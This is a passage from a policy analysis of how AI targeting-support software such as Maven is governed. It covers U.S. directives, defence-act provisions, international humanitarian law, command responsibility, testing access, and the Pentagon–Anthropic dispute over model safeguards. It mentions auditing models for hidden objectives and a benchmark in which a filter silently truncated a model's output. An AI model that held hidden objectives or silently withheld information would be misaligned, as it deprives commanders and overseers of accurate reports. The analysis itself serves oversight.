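The directive uses "verification" in the engineering sense of checking that developers built the system to specification. But it also refers to commander's intent, since its definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

These duties would be useful for Maven, but they probably don't apply to it, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Whether the directive covers a target ranking therefore depends on which system produces it. The directive covers a semi-autonomous weapon's function of pointing out potential targets to its operator, so its testing rules would apply if a missile launcher's own computer ranked ten tanks ahead of three bridging trucks. If Maven produced that list and an officer assigned the first tank to the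 launcher, the rules would apply to the launcher but apparently not to the list.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to any software agent that can select and engage targets on its own. The directive would then cover a program that commands a drone swarm by itself, but still not a list that an officer approves. The paper also suggests a much wider test that would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, including Maven and perhaps the supply officer's route planner.

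The directive may already have changed. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations.

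A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text contains no such rule and sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without a human in the loop. The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That principle is sound, but it makes those people's ability to examine the software more important.

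An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress. Congress has at least asked for more information. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a new provision that covers notifying Congress of waivers and the legal reviews of these weapons.

### Section 1533 and JSP 936

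Section 1533 of the same defence act does cover decision-support software. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating a model. The Pentagon must then assess every major AI system.

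A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other Pentagon work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies, but a targeting tool that one division built for 200 people would not, no matter how many strikes it influenced.

The deadlines are slow compared with the software. The Pentagon had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, which has until June 2027 to finish the framework. The assessments are due by 1 January 2028, 22 months after the Minab strike. The section doesn't require anyone to compare a model's rankings with a commander's priorities, though the team may add elements of its own. The team must also base the level of assessment on the risk of each use, so it could demand more from a program that ranks targets than from one that schedules leave.

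Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of which focus on speeding up adoption.

Britain's rule, Joint Service Publication 936, is broader. It applies to AI across the defence ministry, including software that only gives advice. The main parts of the ministry must each appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, so an analyst who doubts a ranking has someone to tell. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the November 2024 version sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles set one of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how many minutes a duty officer should spend on a target.

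Congress was considering more specific rules in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate draft of the next defence act that would require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. The House draft is less detailed, but one passage fits decision support better than any rule now in force. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the passage would require guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. That wording would cover the list that left out the bridging trucks.

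The Senate draft also forbids planning attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment, which it doesn't define in detail. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive when he worked at the Pentagon. He told NOTUS that he is less worried than others about possible changes to the directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role into law.

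### Precautions and weapons reviews

Whether or not Maven is a weapon, Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones, so the duty can grow as software makes more checks practicable. A headquarters under fire may reasonably skip some comparisons of a building with a recent image if each one takes an analyst 15 minutes, but it has a much weaker excuse for leaving the function switched off if Maven can do the comparison in seconds.

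A tool's output isn't enough by itself, though. Suppose the software at the river marks a farmhouse as empty based on a nine-day-old list of residents. The staff probably have to look at the house if they have a drone overhead, but if their last drone was shot down an hour ago, they may have to decide from the list alone or not strike.

Article 36 of the same protocol applies to states rather than commanders. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this article either, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon acquires or modifies the weapons it covers.

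Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software is a means or method of warfare. The best reason to count it as one is that a program that in practice determines whom a force attacks is part of how the force fights. But the category needs a limit, since maps also affect who gets attacked and nobody reviews them as weapons. A sensible rule would be to review software that names or ranks targets, even if a person approves each one.

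Such a review is limited because it happens before the program is used. A reviewer can check that the program respects the no-strike list, and can insist on another review if the vendor swaps the language model. But nobody can check whether the program will rank vehicles correctly for an order that a brigade commander hasn't written yet.

### What a commander must have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court uses the words "should have known". The test in the First Additional Protocol is whether commanders had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was coming. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki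 Yamashita on a similar principle in 1945.

This doctrine is hard to apply to software because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a program can't commit one. An analyst who honestly relied on a wrong ranking may not have committed one either. The case then depends on whether the commander's own decision to attack on that information was reckless, much as the UN mission concluded about Minab. Military discipline has a lower threshold, since American military law also punishes neglect of duty.

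Suppose a strike at the river kills a family because the software showed their farmhouse as empty. The commander's fault depends heavily on what the commander had been told:

| What the commander had | Probable view of the commander's fault |
| --- | --- |
| A test report showing that the software wrongly marks half of occupied farmhouses as empty | Strong case for recklessness if the commander ordered no other check |
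| A general warning that the lists of residents were old | Depends on whether there was time and a drone to look |
| No warning, but a test report that the staff could have requested | Perhaps negligence, but a weak case for a crime |
| No warning, and an update the night before that nobody announced | Little or none; the fault probably lies with whoever released the update |

These are estimates, because no court appears to have decided such a case. They also show that commanders have an incentive not to ask for test reports, because knowing the results could incriminate them. The phrase "should have known" is meant to remove that incentive, but it can do so only if there is an accepted minimum that every commander is expected to find out.

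For a model that ranks targets, the commander might need to know only which version is running, when and on what kind of terrain it was last tested, which failures the testers found, and how old the data are. None of this requires understanding neural networks. An order that lists these questions would make it easier to establish who was at fault, and would also protect a commander who had asked them and received wrong answers.

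### Who can check what

Only the commander knows what an order is really for, so nobody else can finally settle whether a ranking serves it. Most other checks need time or access that a commander doesn't have. A workable division might look like this:

| Who | What they can check | Access they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commander | Whether the top of the list fits the order; whether a known failure matters in this operation | Known failures, version number, age of the oldest important fact, items the display left out |
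| Technical staff at the headquarters | Paired cases, parallel runs, thresholds, drift | A test copy, the scoring weights, full logs, notice of updates before they take effect |
| Central tester | Rare failures, hidden preferences, differences between suppliers' models | The model's internal weights, records of the training data, logs from every headquarters |
| Vendor | Whether new training data, labels or instructions caused a change; whether retraining fixed it | Examples of failures in a form the force can release |

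A staff officer can use the scoring weights but not the model's internal weights, which take special training and computers to examine. A central tester needs the internal weights for some audits that search for hidden objectives. Giving everyone full access would cost a lot and create more places from which an enemy could steal the model.

Update notices are easier to provide and probably more urgent. Trump's memorandum tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a model the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, some office in Washington will learn of each material change. The brigade at the river benefits only if that office passes the notice on early enough for the staff to rerun its test cases.

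Logs have to record what the software showed, what it filtered out and what the officer did next. They are most valuable when somebody combines those from different headquarters. Suppose 20 headquarters each receive 340 recommendations a day, and one in 10,000 violates a no-strike zone. Each headquarters would see such a failure about once a month and could easily take it for a fluke. A central tester with all the logs would see about 20 a month, enough to notice that most of them came after the same update. This is the best argument for the Senate's proposed record of failures and near misses.

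The vendor's own tests still matter, since the vendor can inspect the training data and try a fix. But the vendor may lose sales if it reports a serious fault, and it doesn't know what the commander wanted. The central tester should use the vendor's results as a starting point.

### Fewer people to do the checking

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a permanent programme of record, which means it has a regular place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. CSIS describes it as effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect all its sensors and forces. Permanent status could help with verification, because a lasting programme office is better able to write access to logs and models into a contract than a unit trying out a prototype.

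The staff for independent testing has shrunk in the meantime. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for realistic testing of weapons and for collecting data once they are in service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff of 94 cut by about half. He cited a review that found redundant and non-essential functions, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make this office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against an adaptive enemy.

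The Pentagon has a point if several offices are repeating the same tests, and the armed services run many trials of their own. But a service that wants to field a system has a reason to read doubtful results generously, and an independent office is useful because it doesn't share that reason. The office's smaller staff would also have to test models that suppliers replace several times a year, whereas a tank may keep the same gun for decades.

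The civilian-harm staff has shrunk even more, and Central Command's team had only one person left before the war against Iran. The written duties apparently remain, since the Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memorandum dated 9 June, still lists the 2023 instruction on civilian harm among its references. Hegseth has argued more generally that restrictive rules of engagement tie soldiers' hands. That argument concerns how much risk to civilians a force should accept. It doesn't explain why a force would want less information about who is in a building, since that information also helps it avoid wasting missiles on non-military targets such as schools.

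Some proposals would add testing capacity. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central repository of test facilities, including university and company sites, and allow regional test hubs. Trump's memorandum called for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress funds it. It also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods. Test ranges and methods still require people to run the trials and interpret the results. The Senate draft would at least have the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills soldiers need to retain, including finding targets without Maven.

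### Who may set limits in the model

A model's maker can also build limits into the model, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether makers should. On 9 January Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

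The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws and withhold money, but soldiers and citizens can't vote on a company's decisions. Trump's memorandum traces accountability from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. The case is also practical, because a force can't plan around software that its supplier might restrict during a war. CSIS argues that such an important capability, like the nuclear arsenal, does not belong inside a private company.

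Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law didn't yet adequately cover the surveillance that AI makes possible. A maker also knows things about its product that a buyer can't easily discover. For example, an aircraft manufacturer states a maximum load, and nobody thinks this interferes with the chain of command. A company normally doesn't have to sell a product for every use a customer wants, particularly when the customer can go to a competitor, as the Pentagon did.

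The comparison with aircraft supports Anthropic only on reliability. The maker is well placed to find out how often a model mistakes a flour truck for a bridging truck, but the government should decide whether that risk is acceptable in a given battle. Limits on surveillance are mainly a political choice, and a legislature has a better claim to make it than a company or a ministry. The government's argument is therefore strongest where Congress has set rules. It is weaker for decision support, where "any lawful use" refers to law that sets few limits and to policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

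It is unclear how far the June memorandum goes. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads it as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text targets companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. One policy is that no company should be able to prevent the use of a model, disable it or modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A limit that the government accepts in a contract could survive if the condition about knowledge and approval applies to all three actions, but probably not if it applies only to modifying the model.

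An undisclosed limit on a model is worse for a commander than a disclosed one, whoever chose it. In MA-Bench, for example, a filter silently cut off Claude's mission briefs. A government instruction that made a model omit certain risks would do the same damage. Commanders need a list of the limits on the model they use and a notice whenever one takes effect.

### The talks of November 2026

International negotiations haven't settled who must check decision-support software or what access they need. On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Such rules would normally not cover a program that ranks targets for a person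 to approve, unless the drafters choose to include it.

The American and Chinese statements that month were broader but much vaguer. China's account of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither side's written statement included this. Bessent's wording could cover Maven because it refers to decisions, not only weapons. But it requires only that a person be involved, and Central Command insists that people approved the strike on the Minab school.
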